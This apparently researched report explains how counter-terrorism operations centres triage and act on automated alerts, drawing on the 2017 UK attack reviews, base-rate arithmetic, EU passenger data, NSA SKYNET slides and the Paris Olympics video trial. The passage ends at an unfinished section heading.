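# Counter-terrorism operations centres: how analysts interpret and act on automated threat detection

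## What a counter-terrorism operations centre does with an alert

A counter-terrorism operations centre brings police, intelligence officers and other officials together to find and stop terrorist plots. Its staff cannot read every message or watch every traveller, so they rely partly on software that examines people, messages, journeys, faces or objects in bulk. When a case looks like a possible threat, the software flags it for attention by raising an alert. Someone must then check whether the alert concerns the right person and points to anything dangerous, and decide what to do.

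Governments keep much of this work secret, though Britain is a partial exception. After four attacks in London and Manchester between March and June 2017, the Home Secretary asked David Anderson, a barrister and former independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, to assess the internal reviews by the police and MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. His report, *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017), describes how intelligence moved through both organisations and where that went wrong. The report provides evidence from counter-terrorism itself, but it covers only a few cases and leaves out secret methods.

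### One alert, from collection to review

In a hypothetical case, MI5 investigated a man and later closed his file. He now orders a chemical that can be used in home-made explosives, and the supplier reports the order.

The process starts with collecting information from suppliers, airlines, informants, foreign agencies and the public. In Britain new intelligence arrives at a single point of entry, where staff record it and begin assessing it at any hour. Mistakes at this step can be mundane. In June 2016 the Italian authorities sent a request about Youssef Zaghba to the wrong MI5 mailbox. He had told officials at Bologna airport that he was travelling as a "terrorist" before changing the word to "tourist", and a year later he was one of the three London Bridge attackers. MI5 has no record of a reply, and the Italians did not follow up. MI5 told Anderson that it would have had no information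 to send back anyway.

The software handles detection. In the invented case, it compares the order with stored records, finds the buyer's phone number in a closed file, and raises an alert. The records limit what it can detect. Italy had also entered Zaghba on a European warning list, but under a marker for serious crime. Anderson explains that a different marker would have automatically identified him as a national security risk. British border staff noted him passing through ports three times while he was on the list.

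The next step is triage, in which people decide which alerts to examine first, later or not at all. MI5 and police staff check whether new intelligence is linked to a current investigation and, if so, send it to that team. Otherwise they weigh the risk it describes, its credibility, whether anyone can act on it, and whether acting would be proportionate. Delay at this stage can make an accurate alert useless. An automated search picked out the Manchester Arena bomber's name, among others, but he attacked before a planned meeting to discuss them.

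A trained analyst then decides whether the alert is genuine. The man who ordered the chemical may clean swimming pools for a living, or he may be a different person who has taken over an old phone number. British practice is to fill such gaps without surveillance or interception where possible. Analysts can mistakenly link a person to intelligence about someone else, or fail to link him to intelligence about himself. MI5 first investigated Khalid Masood in 2010 partly because officers thought he might be a man in Saudi Arabia who could arrange travel for terrorist training. He was not that man, although he killed five people at Westminster seven years later. MI5 also held several pieces of intelligence about a Moroccan called "Rashid" before the London Bridge attack, but analysts identified him as the attacker Rachid Redouane only after it.

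The analyst's conclusion goes into a report for people who may never see the raw data. In Britain these readers work with grades, such as Priority 1 for investigations into credible intelligence of attack planning and Priority 3 for cases where investigators cannot yet tell whether there is a threat. A grade can hide how little anyone knows, so it helps to have a label for cases where too little is known. On 15 May 2017 MI5 and the police changed their assessment of Khuram Butt, who attacked London Bridge 19 days later, from "medium" risk to "unresolved", meaning that they needed more intelligence.

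Senior officers choose the response. They might send someone to talk to the man, put him under surveillance, have police question him at an airport, arrest him, or leave him alone for now. Their choice depends on what else is happening that week. MI5 suspended its investigation of Butt on 21 March 2017 because it needed the investigators for more urgent cases. It reopened the investigation on 5 May, and the case was active on the day of his attack. MI5's own review team later judged the suspension appropriate given the resources available. That may well be right, but it means a correct alert about a dangerous person can still be set aside for lack of staff.

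The last step is review, when someone compares the decision with what happened. MI5 reviews each active file every quarter, and outside oversight bodies also examine some decisions. Review is prone to selection bias because completed attacks attract most of the attention. Two of the 2017 attackers were closed subjects of interest, the British term for people once investigated for terrorism whose cases are no longer active. Anderson warns against concluding from those attacks alone that MI5 had been watching the wrong people, because active investigations already covered the overwhelming majority of those behind the 20 Islamist plots that the authorities had foiled since 2013.

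Real cases are less orderly than this sequence. British staff make decisions at every stage, beginning at the point of entry, and revise the grade as they learn more. An alert may go back to triage several times.

### Four kinds of centre

Centres with similar names can do quite different jobs, and the useful distinction is which decisions their staff make.

Some centres affect alerts indirectly, by setting priorities that shape what intelligence collectors look for. Australia's government opened its Counter-Terrorism Control Centre in October 2010, after the failed attack on Northwest Airlines flight 253 the previous Christmas had exposed weaknesses in how agencies shared information. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Counter-Terrorism White Paper* (2010) had presented the centre as a way to integrate the country's counter-terrorism intelligence. According to PM Transcripts'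 *Opening of the Counter-Terrorism Control Centre* (2010), its staff manage priorities, identify what intelligence the country needs and integrate the collection and distribution of that intelligence. The domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, hosts the centre, which includes representatives from the federal police and from the overseas and signals intelligence agencies.

London's Counter Terrorism Operations Centre houses joint investigations. It grew out of the 2017 attacks and the reviews that Anderson assessed. Counter Terrorism Policing's *First elements of new Counter Terrorism Operations Centre in London unveiled* describes a working operations suite in June 2021, with a forensics laboratory to follow and other teams due to move in over four years. City Hall and the Metropolitan Police contributed £412 million. The plan was to put the London-based parts of counter-terrorism policing,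 the intelligence agencies and the criminal justice system in one building. MI5's *Where we work* gives the purpose as "minute-by-minute collaboration". An analyst who judges an alert may sit near the officer who will act on it, which should shorten the handover, though neither page includes a measurement of this.

Border targeting centres make decisions about travellers, often with the departure time as the deadline. At the US National Targeting Center, run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP), staff check passenger details against government lists and apply rules meant to identify risky travellers who are not on any list. Analysts at the centre screen the traveller first. The alert then passes to officers at the port of entry, who may send a person on the watchlist to secondary inspection, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. FedScoop's *Pre-flight screening programs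 need better metrics, baselines* reported that a congressional watchdog found CBP had a data-driven process for flagging travellers but no data-driven way to measure whether it worked.

Operators in camera control rooms have the least time to act on an alert, because the person on screen may soon walk out of view. They watch live video from streets, stations or stadiums, and software may flag a face that resembles one on a watchlist, or a bag that nobody has collected. The operator then decides whether to send an officer. Most of these rooms deal mainly with ordinary crime and public safety rather than terrorism.

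Australia's newest centre belongs mostly with the joint investigators, but it works online. The Counter Terrorism Online Centre shares the abbreviation CTOC with the London centre. Sarkar and Askarzai's *Watching the Web* places its announcement, on 6 May 2026, in the aftermath of the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025. The government gave it A$74 million over two years, and Xinhua's *Australian authorities open dedicated hub to track online youth radicalization* (2026) records its opening on 13 November. ASIO and the federal police run it jointly. The announcement by home affairs minister Tony Burke, *$74 Million Boost to Fight Terrorism and Online Threats*, describes investigators and analysts who monitor high-risk online spaces, assess credible threats and coordinate disruption, sometimes through covert contact with suspects, but it mentions no automated detector. Many of the people concerned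 are very young. A police commander told newspapers that 37 minors had faced terrorism charges in four years, 32 of them in the last two. Choosing a response is presumably harder with children, since a correct alert may warrant help from a family or school as much as an arrest.

### Why centres adopted automated detection

MI5's *Publication of David Anderson QC's Report on The Terrorist Attacks* (2017) reported well over 500 live investigations in December 2017, involving more than 3,000 active subjects of interest, and a growing pool of more than 20,000 people whom MI5 had previously investigated. Each active subject has a lead investigator and a quarterly review, which comes to roughly 12,000 reviews a year. Reviewing the former subjects every quarter as well would add another 80,000. No one proposed that, and most of those people had presumably done nothing to justify it.

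But ignoring closed subjects was risky too, because new intelligence could be added to a file that nobody was monitoring and go unread. MI5 had been trying to reduce that risk since 2015. Its staff had also built a process that used automated techniques to look for signs of renewed activity among closed subjects. When they ran it across more than 20,000 people, it produced a small number of names for closer examination. Automated detection is attractive in practice because it reduces a population too large for anyone to review to a list short enough to cover in a meeting.

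The 2017 reviewers' first major recommendation was better use of data, including wider use of bulk personal datasets (large collections of records, mostly about people of no intelligence interest) and improvements to the tool for closed subjects. They also wanted more cooperation with private companies to detect suspicious purchases of explosive ingredients. *2017 Terrorist Attacks MI5 and CTP Reviews Implementation Stock-Take* (Anderson, 2019) reviewed progress, and the use of data and the management of closed subjects were two of the areas it examined in most depth.

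In 2017, even a perfect search of the closed files with such a tool would have found at most two of the six attackers. Those two were closed subjects, Butt was under active investigation, and MI5 had never investigated the other three. Any name the tool flagged would still have needed an investigator with time to pursue it.

### Lists, patterns and the unusual

Matching against a list is the simplest kind of detection. Software compares a name, face, passport or phone number with records of people already of interest. It cannot find someone who isn't on the list, and it can confuse one person with another. In US border screening, the government's Automated Targeting System draws on the terrorist watchlist, visa records, refused visas and death records, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update*. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled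 as a Threat* counted at least ten screening lists and processes at the airport security agency and at least ten more at the border agency. It also found that officials had misidentified US citizens as watchlist matches.

To search for a known pattern of behaviour, analysts write a rule or train software on past cases, and the software flags whoever fits. The National Targeting Center's rules work this way, as do checks for purchases of explosive ingredients. This can catch people who are on no list, but only if they behave as earlier plotters did and most ordinary people don't. The second condition is hard to meet. Before the Westminster attack, Masood hired a car and bought two carving knives from a supermarket. A rule that flagged everyone who did either would overwhelm a centre with alerts about people going on holiday or cooking a meal.

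Anomaly detection software builds a model of normal activity, such as the usual movements through a station or the usual contacts of an account, and raises an alert when something departs from it. Because it does not need a description of a terrorist, it could in principle notice a method of attack that nobody has seen before. But most unusual behaviour has a harmless cause, such as a new job, an illness, a divorce or a missed train, and the alert alone gives an analyst little idea of what to look for.

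A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can help with each of these. It can recognise different spellings of one name across alphabets. It can apply a rule that an analyst has written in plain words, such as "threatens a named place", and catch messages that use none of the expected keywords. It can also translate a conversation, gather the relevant entries from a long file and draft a summary, so it affects adjudication and reporting as well as detection. The new risk is that a model may misread a joke or a quotation as a threat, or add a detail that appears in no source, in a paragraph that reads as smoothly as a correct one. Analysts therefore need the original messages beside the summary.

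### Counting true and false alerts

The same few quantities measure how well any kind of detection works. As an invented example, suppose that software examines 1,000 cases, of which 10 are genuine threats.

| | Genuine threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 (hits) | 99 (false alerts) | 108 |
| No alert | 1 (miss) | 891 (correctly ignored) | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of genuine threats among everything the software examines, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of genuine threats that it flags, here 9 in 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 in 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are genuine, here 9 in 108, or about 8%. Analysts therefore see eleven false alerts in every twelve, even though the software catches nine in ten threats.

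People often confuse the hit rate with precision, and a vendor who advertises "90% accuracy" may mean either of them or something else. The link between them runs through the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-positive rate,

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When threats are rare, *b* is tiny, and the harmless cases in the second half of the denominator far outnumber the real threats in the first. If the same software worked through 20,000 closed files, 20 of which belonged to people who had returned to terrorism, it would flag 18 of the 20, together with 1,998 people who had not. Its precision would fall below 1%.

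Most detectors give each case a score, and the software raises an alert when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold generally removes false alerts but also loses some hits. MI5's search of its closed files yielded only a small number of names, so its false-positive rate must have been far below 10%. The number of cases it missed as a result is not public, and MI5 itself may not know it, because a table like the one above requires the true answer for all 1,000 cases, and nobody goes on to investigate the people a detector passes over.

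## Choosing what to detect and where to set the threshold

Before a centre receives its first alert, someone has to decide what the software will look for and how high a case must score before an analyst sees it. These choices largely determine how many harmless people the centre looks into for each real threat it finds. Simple arithmetic gives this ratio for any detector, but real figures to use in it are scarce, and most of the public ones mix terrorism with other crime or with crowd safety.

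### How rarity swamps a good detector

Suppose that software screens 50 million travellers, 100 of whom are dangerous. It has a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be very good for a system that sees little more than bookings. It flags 90 of the dangerous travellers. It also flags 0.1% of the 49,999,900 harmless ones, or about 50,000 people. That gives a precision of

90 / (90 + 50,000) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18%.

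Analysts would meet about 556 false alerts for every genuine one.

With *b*, *h* and *f* again standing for the base rate, hit rate and false-positive rate, genuine alerts make up a share *bh* of all cases and false alerts a share (1 − *b*)*f*. The formula for precision uses both shares, but it is often more useful to compare them directly:

genuine alerts / false alerts = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*h* / *f*].

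The odds that a traveller picked at random is dangerous are *b* / (1 − *b*), here 1 to 499,999. An alert multiplies those odds by *h* / *f*, here 900. An alert is therefore strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to about 1 to 556, so a flagged traveller is still almost certainly harmless.

Even if the software caught all 100 dangerous travellers, precision would rise only to 0.20%. For half the alerts to be genuine, false alerts would have to fall to 90, which requires a false-positive rate of 90 / 49,999,900, or about 0.00018% (one harmless traveller in 556,000). A test on 100,000 harmless records would be too small to confirm such a rate. Even if the software flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.003%, which would produce 1,500 false alerts among the 50 million travellers and put precision below 6%.

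### What each mistake costs

A precision of 0.18% may still be good enough, depending on what an alert sets off and what it might prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a particular case is a threat, *C*_F the cost of a false alert and *C*_M the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_F, because it is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pC*_M. The alert is the cheaper choice when *pC*_M is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*_F, which rearranges to

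*p* > *C*_F / (*C*_F + *C*_M).

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alert, the software should flag any case with more than a 1% probability of being a real threat. If a miss is 10,000 times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 0.01%.

The rule applies to each case separately, so precision averaged over all alerts is a poor guide to applying it. Cases that only just pass the threshold are less likely to be genuine than the average alert. A precision of 0.18% could come from a few hundred strong alerts and tens of thousands that were too weak to justify raising. The rule also requires an actual probability, but many detectors only rank cases. Converting a ranking into probabilities takes many past cases with known outcomes, which counter-terrorism rarely has.

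The expected harm from a miss is smaller than the harm from an attack, because a correct alert does not always lead to the attack being stopped. MI5's automated search picked out the Manchester bomber's name, and he attacked anyway. If one correct alert in ten led someone to prevent an attack, the expected harm from each miss would be about a tenth of the harm from an attack. The harm from a false alert varies even more, from a minute of an analyst's time to a missed flight or an armed arrest. A centre therefore needs several thresholds, with a low one for looking at a record and much higher ones for acting against a person.

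Limited staffing can force the threshold up further. The cost rule assumes that someone checks every alert. If it justifies 50,000 alerts a year but the team can check only 5,000, the best the team can do is check the 5,000 most probable cases. Any false alert among them then wastes analysts' time and may also displace a genuine one.

People disagree about how serious missed attackers and false alerts are partly because the consequences fall on different people. An agency takes the blame for a missed attacker, while the traveller suffers much of the harm from a false alert. An agency that sets its own threshold therefore has a reason to set it low, at least until its staff complain. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, suggested that some Americans might accept investigations of 1% of the population to prevent another September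 11, and that fewer would accept 5% or 10%. They themselves objected mainly on practical grounds, because 1% was 3 million people and investigating them would take investigators away from genuine leads.

### Passenger records in Europe

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which may include the itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. Under a 2016 EU directive, national units compare these records with police databases and with risk criteria, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than an ordinary traveller would choose. Staff must review every match before anyone acts on it.

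The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives the results as shares of all passengers whose data the units collected. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59% of them, and after human review the units passed 0.11% to the police or other authorities. That was about 19% of the flagged passengers. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%, so the units passed on 16% of those flagged. At the 2019 rates, 295,000 of every 50 million passengers would be flagged and 55,000 passed on.

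The Commission presented these percentages as evidence of targeted results. Reviewers did discard four matches in five, many of them presumably people who shared a name with someone on a list, but the percentages do not measure the system's precision. Passing review means only that a passenger deserves a closer look, and the percentages do not include what the police found when they looked. They also cover terrorism and serious crime together, and most of the successes that the Commission describes concern fugitives, drugs, trafficking or money laundering. In one of them, a unit wrote criteria after several drug smugglers were arrested and then caught another with 4 kg of heroin. One terrorism case did start from risk criteria, which suggested that a passenger might be heading for a training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that he was involved in a violent extremist organisation.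 The EU's Court of Justice restricted this kind of processing in 2022, so the figures come from an earlier and broader version of the system.

### A search for couriers in 55 million phone records

*SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency, describes an experiment to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan by their behaviour alone, using phone records. Analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers and measured 80 features of how each phone travelled and communicated. They then looked for similar phones among about 55 million that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

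To test the method, the analysts left out one of the seven couriers at a time, trained the software on the other six and a random sample of phones, and checked whether it could find the missing one. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the best version flagged 0.18% of the random phones. That rate fell to 0.008% after the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

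Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that the 0.18% false-positive rate would produce about 99,000 false alerts among 55 million phones, and the improved rate about 4,400. If there were 100 couriers to find, a number made up for illustration, the software would flag 50 of them, and about 1% of its alerts at the improved rate would be correct.

Even that estimate is based on little data. The analysts measured false alerts on 100,000 random phones, so the rate of 0.008% represents eight phones. They measured the hit rate on only seven couriers, so a true rate anywhere between roughly 20% and 80% would fit the result. They also assumed that every random phone belonged to an innocent person.

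The software still did better than chance, since 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance and a random selection would be expected to include fewer than one. But among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged to a man whom the slides list as both an Al Jazeera employee and a member of al-Qaeda. The slides give no evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda. Journalists who cover militants travel to meet them and take their calls, so phone records alone may not distinguish a journalist from a courier. The slides call the results preliminary, and Popular Science pointed out that nobody outside the agency knows whether it improved the method, used it or dropped it.

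### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

France chose much easier things to detect. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, parliament allowed software to analyse live video at large events particularly exposed to terrorism or other serious danger. The law banned facial recognition, and a decree limited the software to eight situations, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, dangerous crowding and people entering closed areas. A French Senate report, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), counted 47 deployments using about 800 cameras. The official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), includes counts from the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the Paris police.

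| Event | User and period | Alerts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Police, Paralympics | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| Entry to a closed area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| Entry to a closed area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 660 | 74% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Police, Paralympics | 21 | 21 | 100% |
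| Sudden crowd movement | Police, Paralympics | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Fire | Police, Paralympics | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 42 | 22% |

Each user decided what counted as correct, so small differences between their results mean little. Results differ much more between types of event. A person on a railway track is common, visible and easy to define. For an abandoned bag, the software has to identify the owner, who may be sitting down, standing behind the bag or just outside the picture. It also mistook benches, cleaning machines and puddles for luggage. The committee judged performance very poor for fires and for people who had fallen to the ground. Car headlights and illuminated signs set off fire alerts, and in Cannes the software once mistook the pavement for a fallen person.

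Few of the correct alerts were useful. During the Olympics, RATP recorded 1,569 correct alerts and sent 14 of them to its command post. SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects in the same period. Of these, 102 were correct, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment, so only 21, or 8% of all the alerts, were worth an operator's attention. The committee attributed the small number of interventions partly to the exceptional number of police on the ground, who would have spotted most problems themselves. Even so, these systems only detect events. Their high precision for people on the tracks is possible because many people walk there, and staff still have to work out whether any of them is dangerous.

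The trial also showed how staffing affects where a threshold is set. At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alerts, of which operators dealt with 25,639, and none required sending an officer. The city raised the threshold for later events to reduce the workload, and both managers and operators called the change decisive. Across all the Cannes events, one alert led officers to go and check, and it concerned a blunt katana won at a funfair. RATP set the speed that triggers a crowd-movement alert so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics.

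Users rarely measured misses, so it is hard to know how many events the software missed because of these settings. Measuring misses properly would have required people to watch the same video without the software's help. The committee had asked for staged tests, such as leaving a bag on purpose, and for checks on samples of video, but users made such checks only occasionally.

Dumont and de La Gontrie concluded that the results were too limited to justify keeping the technology permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial. All four users wanted to continue. The legal authority expired on 31 March 2025, and in April the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it, according to a later legal submission by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale states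 that a law of 20 March 2026 set a new end date of 31 December 2027. The government then sought an extension to the end of 2030 through a wider security bill known as RIPOST, which was also meant to cover public buildings at particular risk of terrorism. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, deputies from the Green group, proposed keeping the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, and La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the measures adopted.

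### Are attacks too rare to predict?

Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in 2006 that predictive data mining, which searches the population for suspicious patterns, would never find unknown terrorists. They distinguished it from following links from a known suspect.

Jonas and Harper argued that software has no stable pattern of terrorism to learn, because terrorists carry out few attacks and plan each one differently. Companies that look for card fraud, by contrast, can train software on many thousands of known frauds a year. Marketers have millions of purchases to learn from, and still more than 90% of the people they target do not buy. Jonas and Harper thought that looking for anomalies instead could be worse than searching at random, because plotters can take care to behave normally.

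A medical test for a disease that one American in a thousand has illustrates the base-rate problem. With a 1% false-positive rate, the test would send almost 3 million healthy people for a biopsy to find 297,000 patients. Terrorists are far rarer than these patients, so a detection system with the same error rates would produce many more false alarms for each terrorist it found.

After September 11, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people who might have ties to terrorism and produced a list of 1,200 names that included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper describe this as a false-positive rate above 99%, meaning that over 99% of the names on the list were wrong. The usual false-positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, which was about 0.0004% in a country of nearly 300 million people. The search still produced 239 wrong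 names for each hijacker, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attack and how.

The argument that software has too few past attacks to learn from has weakened since 2006, because a language model can apply a written description of a threat without thousands of examples. But the description still has to fit plotters and exclude nearly everyone else, and a description of Khalid Masood's purchases before the Westminster attack would have fitted a great many shoppers. The calculation has not changed. Better software can lower the false-positive rate, but in the traveller example the rate would have to fall 556-fold for even half the alerts to be right.

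Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper in testimony to the US Senate, defending the need for predictive tools in counter-terrorism. In written answers after the same hearing, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it hard to tell which government programmes used data mining and whether it worked. This secrecy remains a problem for both sides, since a successful programme might well be secret too.

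### Ways around the base rate

One way round the problem is to search a smaller group with a higher proportion of threats. In the invented example of 20,000 closed MI5 files, 20 people had returned to terrorism, a base rate 500 times higher than among the 50 million travellers. The detector that achieved 0.18% precision on the travellers would flag 18 of those 20 people and about 20 others, so nearly half its alerts would be genuine. Jonas and Harper themselves make an exception for data already known to contain a high proportion of real terrorist information.

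A search limited to closed subjects cannot find anyone else, and would have missed four of the six attackers in Britain in 2017. The false-positive rate may also rise, because the harmless people in this group look more like the targets than the general public does. In early SKYNET tests, the software's false-positive and miss rates were equal, at between 10% and 20%. It performed much worse when analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. So the arithmetic for closed files is encouraging only if the detector works as well on former suspects as on the general public, which a centre would have to test.

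The centre can also add filters. Suppose a further check keeps 90% of the genuine alerts about travellers and only 1% of the false ones. It would leave 81 genuine alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of 14%. Another check of the same quality would leave about 73 genuine alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 94%. The centre would then have missed about 27 of the 100 dangerous travellers, which may be acceptable.

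This works only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If a man triggers an alert by taking an unusual route to visit a sick relative, a check of his last-minute booking and one-way ticket will probably be wrong about him for the same reason. If half the false alerts passed the second check, precision would be 0.3%. A useful filter therefore needs new information, such as a date of birth to distinguish two people with the same name. Human review of European passenger data removed about four matches in five, which is valuable but far short of 99 in 100. It also helps to start with unobtrusive checks that take little work, so that most harmless people drop out before anyone contacts them.

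Jonas and Harper preferred to start with people already known to be dangerous and follow their connections. Before September 11, US authorities knew of two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and in August 2001 an FBI analyst realised that al-Mihdhar might be in the country. The FBI gave one agent, who had never handled a counter-terrorism lead, 30 days to search. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book, and the hijackers shared flats, addresses, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number, so finding these two could have led investigators to others.

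This is probably the best of the three approaches when there is a known suspect to start from, because the base rate of plotters is much higher among a plotter's close contacts than among the public. It is also easier to explain to a court. But it cannot find a person with no known connection to a suspect. The search also widens quickly: if everyone has 100 contacts, it covers up to 10,000 people at two steps and a million at three, where the base-rate problem returns. Jonas and Harper acknowledge that they had the benefit of hindsight. In 2001 the two men were among many leads, and in 2017 MI5 held intelligence about "Rashid" but could not tell who he was.

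### Who receives the false alerts

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 5 million of the 50 million travellers have names that the software often confuses with names on a watchlist, so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. This group would account for 25,000 of the 70,000 false alerts, or 36%, though it makes up only 10% of travellers. The overall rate of 0.14% would not reveal this difference. Frequent travellers in the group might also be stopped repeatedly, because the same name produces the same mistake on every trip.

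Such errors can come from the choice of target as well as from the software. Asher's search for possible terrorists used ethnicity and religion as key elements, so its false alerts were about Muslims by design. In the French trial, the software sometimes mistook people for abandoned objects when they sat or stood still. The committee noted that this happened to homeless people in particular, although nobody had set out to detect them.

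Even with equal error rates, a detector can raise questions of fairness if base rates differ between groups. If one group has a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and another 1 in a million, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate for both would have a precision of 0.9% for the first and 0.09% for the second. Officers who treated both groups' alerts alike would be wrong more often about the second group. Separate thresholds could make precision equal, but the error rates would then differ. A centre has to choose which inequality to accept, usually without knowing the true base rates, since recorded cases depend partly on whom the police have investigated.

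The EU directive on passenger data bans risk criteria based on race, religion, political opinion and similar characteristics. In its 2020 review, the European Commission found that four member states had not correctly written this ban into national law. National authorities told the Commission that their systems automatically block or delete such data. That prevents direct use of the data, but a route or a travel agency can still be closely associated with one community. Deletion also makes unequal treatment harder to detect, because a unit that holds no such data cannot compare false-positive rates between religious or ethnic groups.

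## Dividing the work between software and analysts

Once a centre has a detector and a threshold, it must decide how much of the remaining work to give to software. Software can collect the records behind an alert, summarise them, recommend a response and sometimes carry it out. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from defence intelligence, corporate cyber security and experiments on unrelated tasks. The main example from counter-terrorism is an INTERPOL operation in June 2026.

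### What software can take over

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that people share with machines into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. At the lowest level of the researchers' scale, a person does everything. Around the middle, the software suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it carries out the option unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person. The researchers advised designers to consider first how each choice would affect people's workload, awareness and skills, and then how reliable the software was and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be.

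A centre can automate most of its information gathering. Software can receive reports at any hour, match different spellings of a name and pull the related files together. It could also have forwarded the misdirected Italian request about Youssef Zaghba and reminded both sides that nobody had answered. But software collects only from the sources connected to it, and an analyst looking at a screen full of information may not notice that a source is missing. The law also limits which records a centre may search and for what purposes.

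Analysis suits partial automation, in which software scores, translates or summarises material and the analyst can open the originals. *A sea change for intelligence analysis*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, argues for such tools. It says that inconsistent and biased human judgements can send counter-terrorism resources after the wrong target or leave a threat unnoticed, and that software does not suffer from stress or tiredness. But software also repeats its mistakes. A program that misreads a slang word will misread it in every message, whereas two tired analysts will probably make different errors.

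Software can list possible responses or recommend one. That helps when a flight leaves in 20 minutes, and it may make outcomes more consistent across similar cases. But a recommendation can reflect only what is in the data, which may not show that the surveillance team is already busy or that the suspect is another agency's informant. Someone also has to explain the decision later to a court or an oversight body, and citing the software's recommendation is a poor explanation.

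Whether software should take an action automatically depends mostly on whether the action can be undone. Software can safely save video before it is overwritten, or request a missing date of birth from an airline. Stopping a traveller or sending armed officers is riskier to automate, because the harm may come before anyone notices the mistake. Giving an analyst 60 seconds to object doesn't guarantee human control, because the software will go ahead if the analyst is busy with another alert.

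### Three ways to combine two judgements

Software can filter cases before an analyst sees them, judge the same cases separately, or review what the analyst has decided. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a centre has 10,000 files, 100 of which concern genuine threats. The software flags 90% of the genuine threats and 5% of the other files, while an analyst flags 80% of the genuine threats they read about and 2% of the other files they read. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, and that a colleague with the same error rates as the analyst settles any disagreement in the last two arrangements.

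| Arrangement | Files that people read | Threats found | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software filters first | 585 | 72 | 10 |
| Software and analyst judge separately | 10,000, then 699 disagreements | 93 | 23 |
| Software reviews the analyst's dismissals | 10,000, then 503 reopened files | 94 | 208 |

When the software filters the files first, the analyst reads only the 585 it flags. The analyst correctly dismisses nearly all the false alerts, but also dismisses 18 real threats and never sees the 10 that the software missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged files would only partly help to find those 10. They are spread among 9,415 files, so a sample of 500 would contain about 0.5 threats on average, and an analyst who found none could conclude little about how many the software had missed.

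Having the analyst and the software assess files separately can catch mistakes that only one of them makes, but not the two threats that both miss or the 10 or so harmless people whom both flag. The analyst has to decide before seeing the software's result, since people tend to give software output more weight than it deserves (automation bias). The main obstacle is time. At ten minutes a file, reading only the files left by the filter takes about 98 hours, while reading all 10,000 takes 1,667 hours, roughly a working year for one person.

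Reviewing dismissals recovers most of the threats that the analyst missed. The software reopens 18 of those 20 files, along with 485 about harmless people, and the colleague looks at them again. But nobody checks the analyst's decisions to flag 198 harmless people. If the software reviewed those decisions too, the counts would be the same as for separate judgement. Unlike software that judges separately, a reviewing program can also read the analyst's reasons and point out, for instance, that a report ignores a second phone number. However, a language model may agree with a conclusion because it is stated confidently. Review also cannot find threats in files that never reached the analyst.

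Most centres need some kind of filter. They can still use the other arrangements on the cases that pass it, but only with a different program, because the original detector has already flagged every file in the queue and its result would conflict with every dismissal. The table also makes all three arrangements look better than they are, because the cases that are hard for software are often hard for analysts too.

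### Operation Shams II

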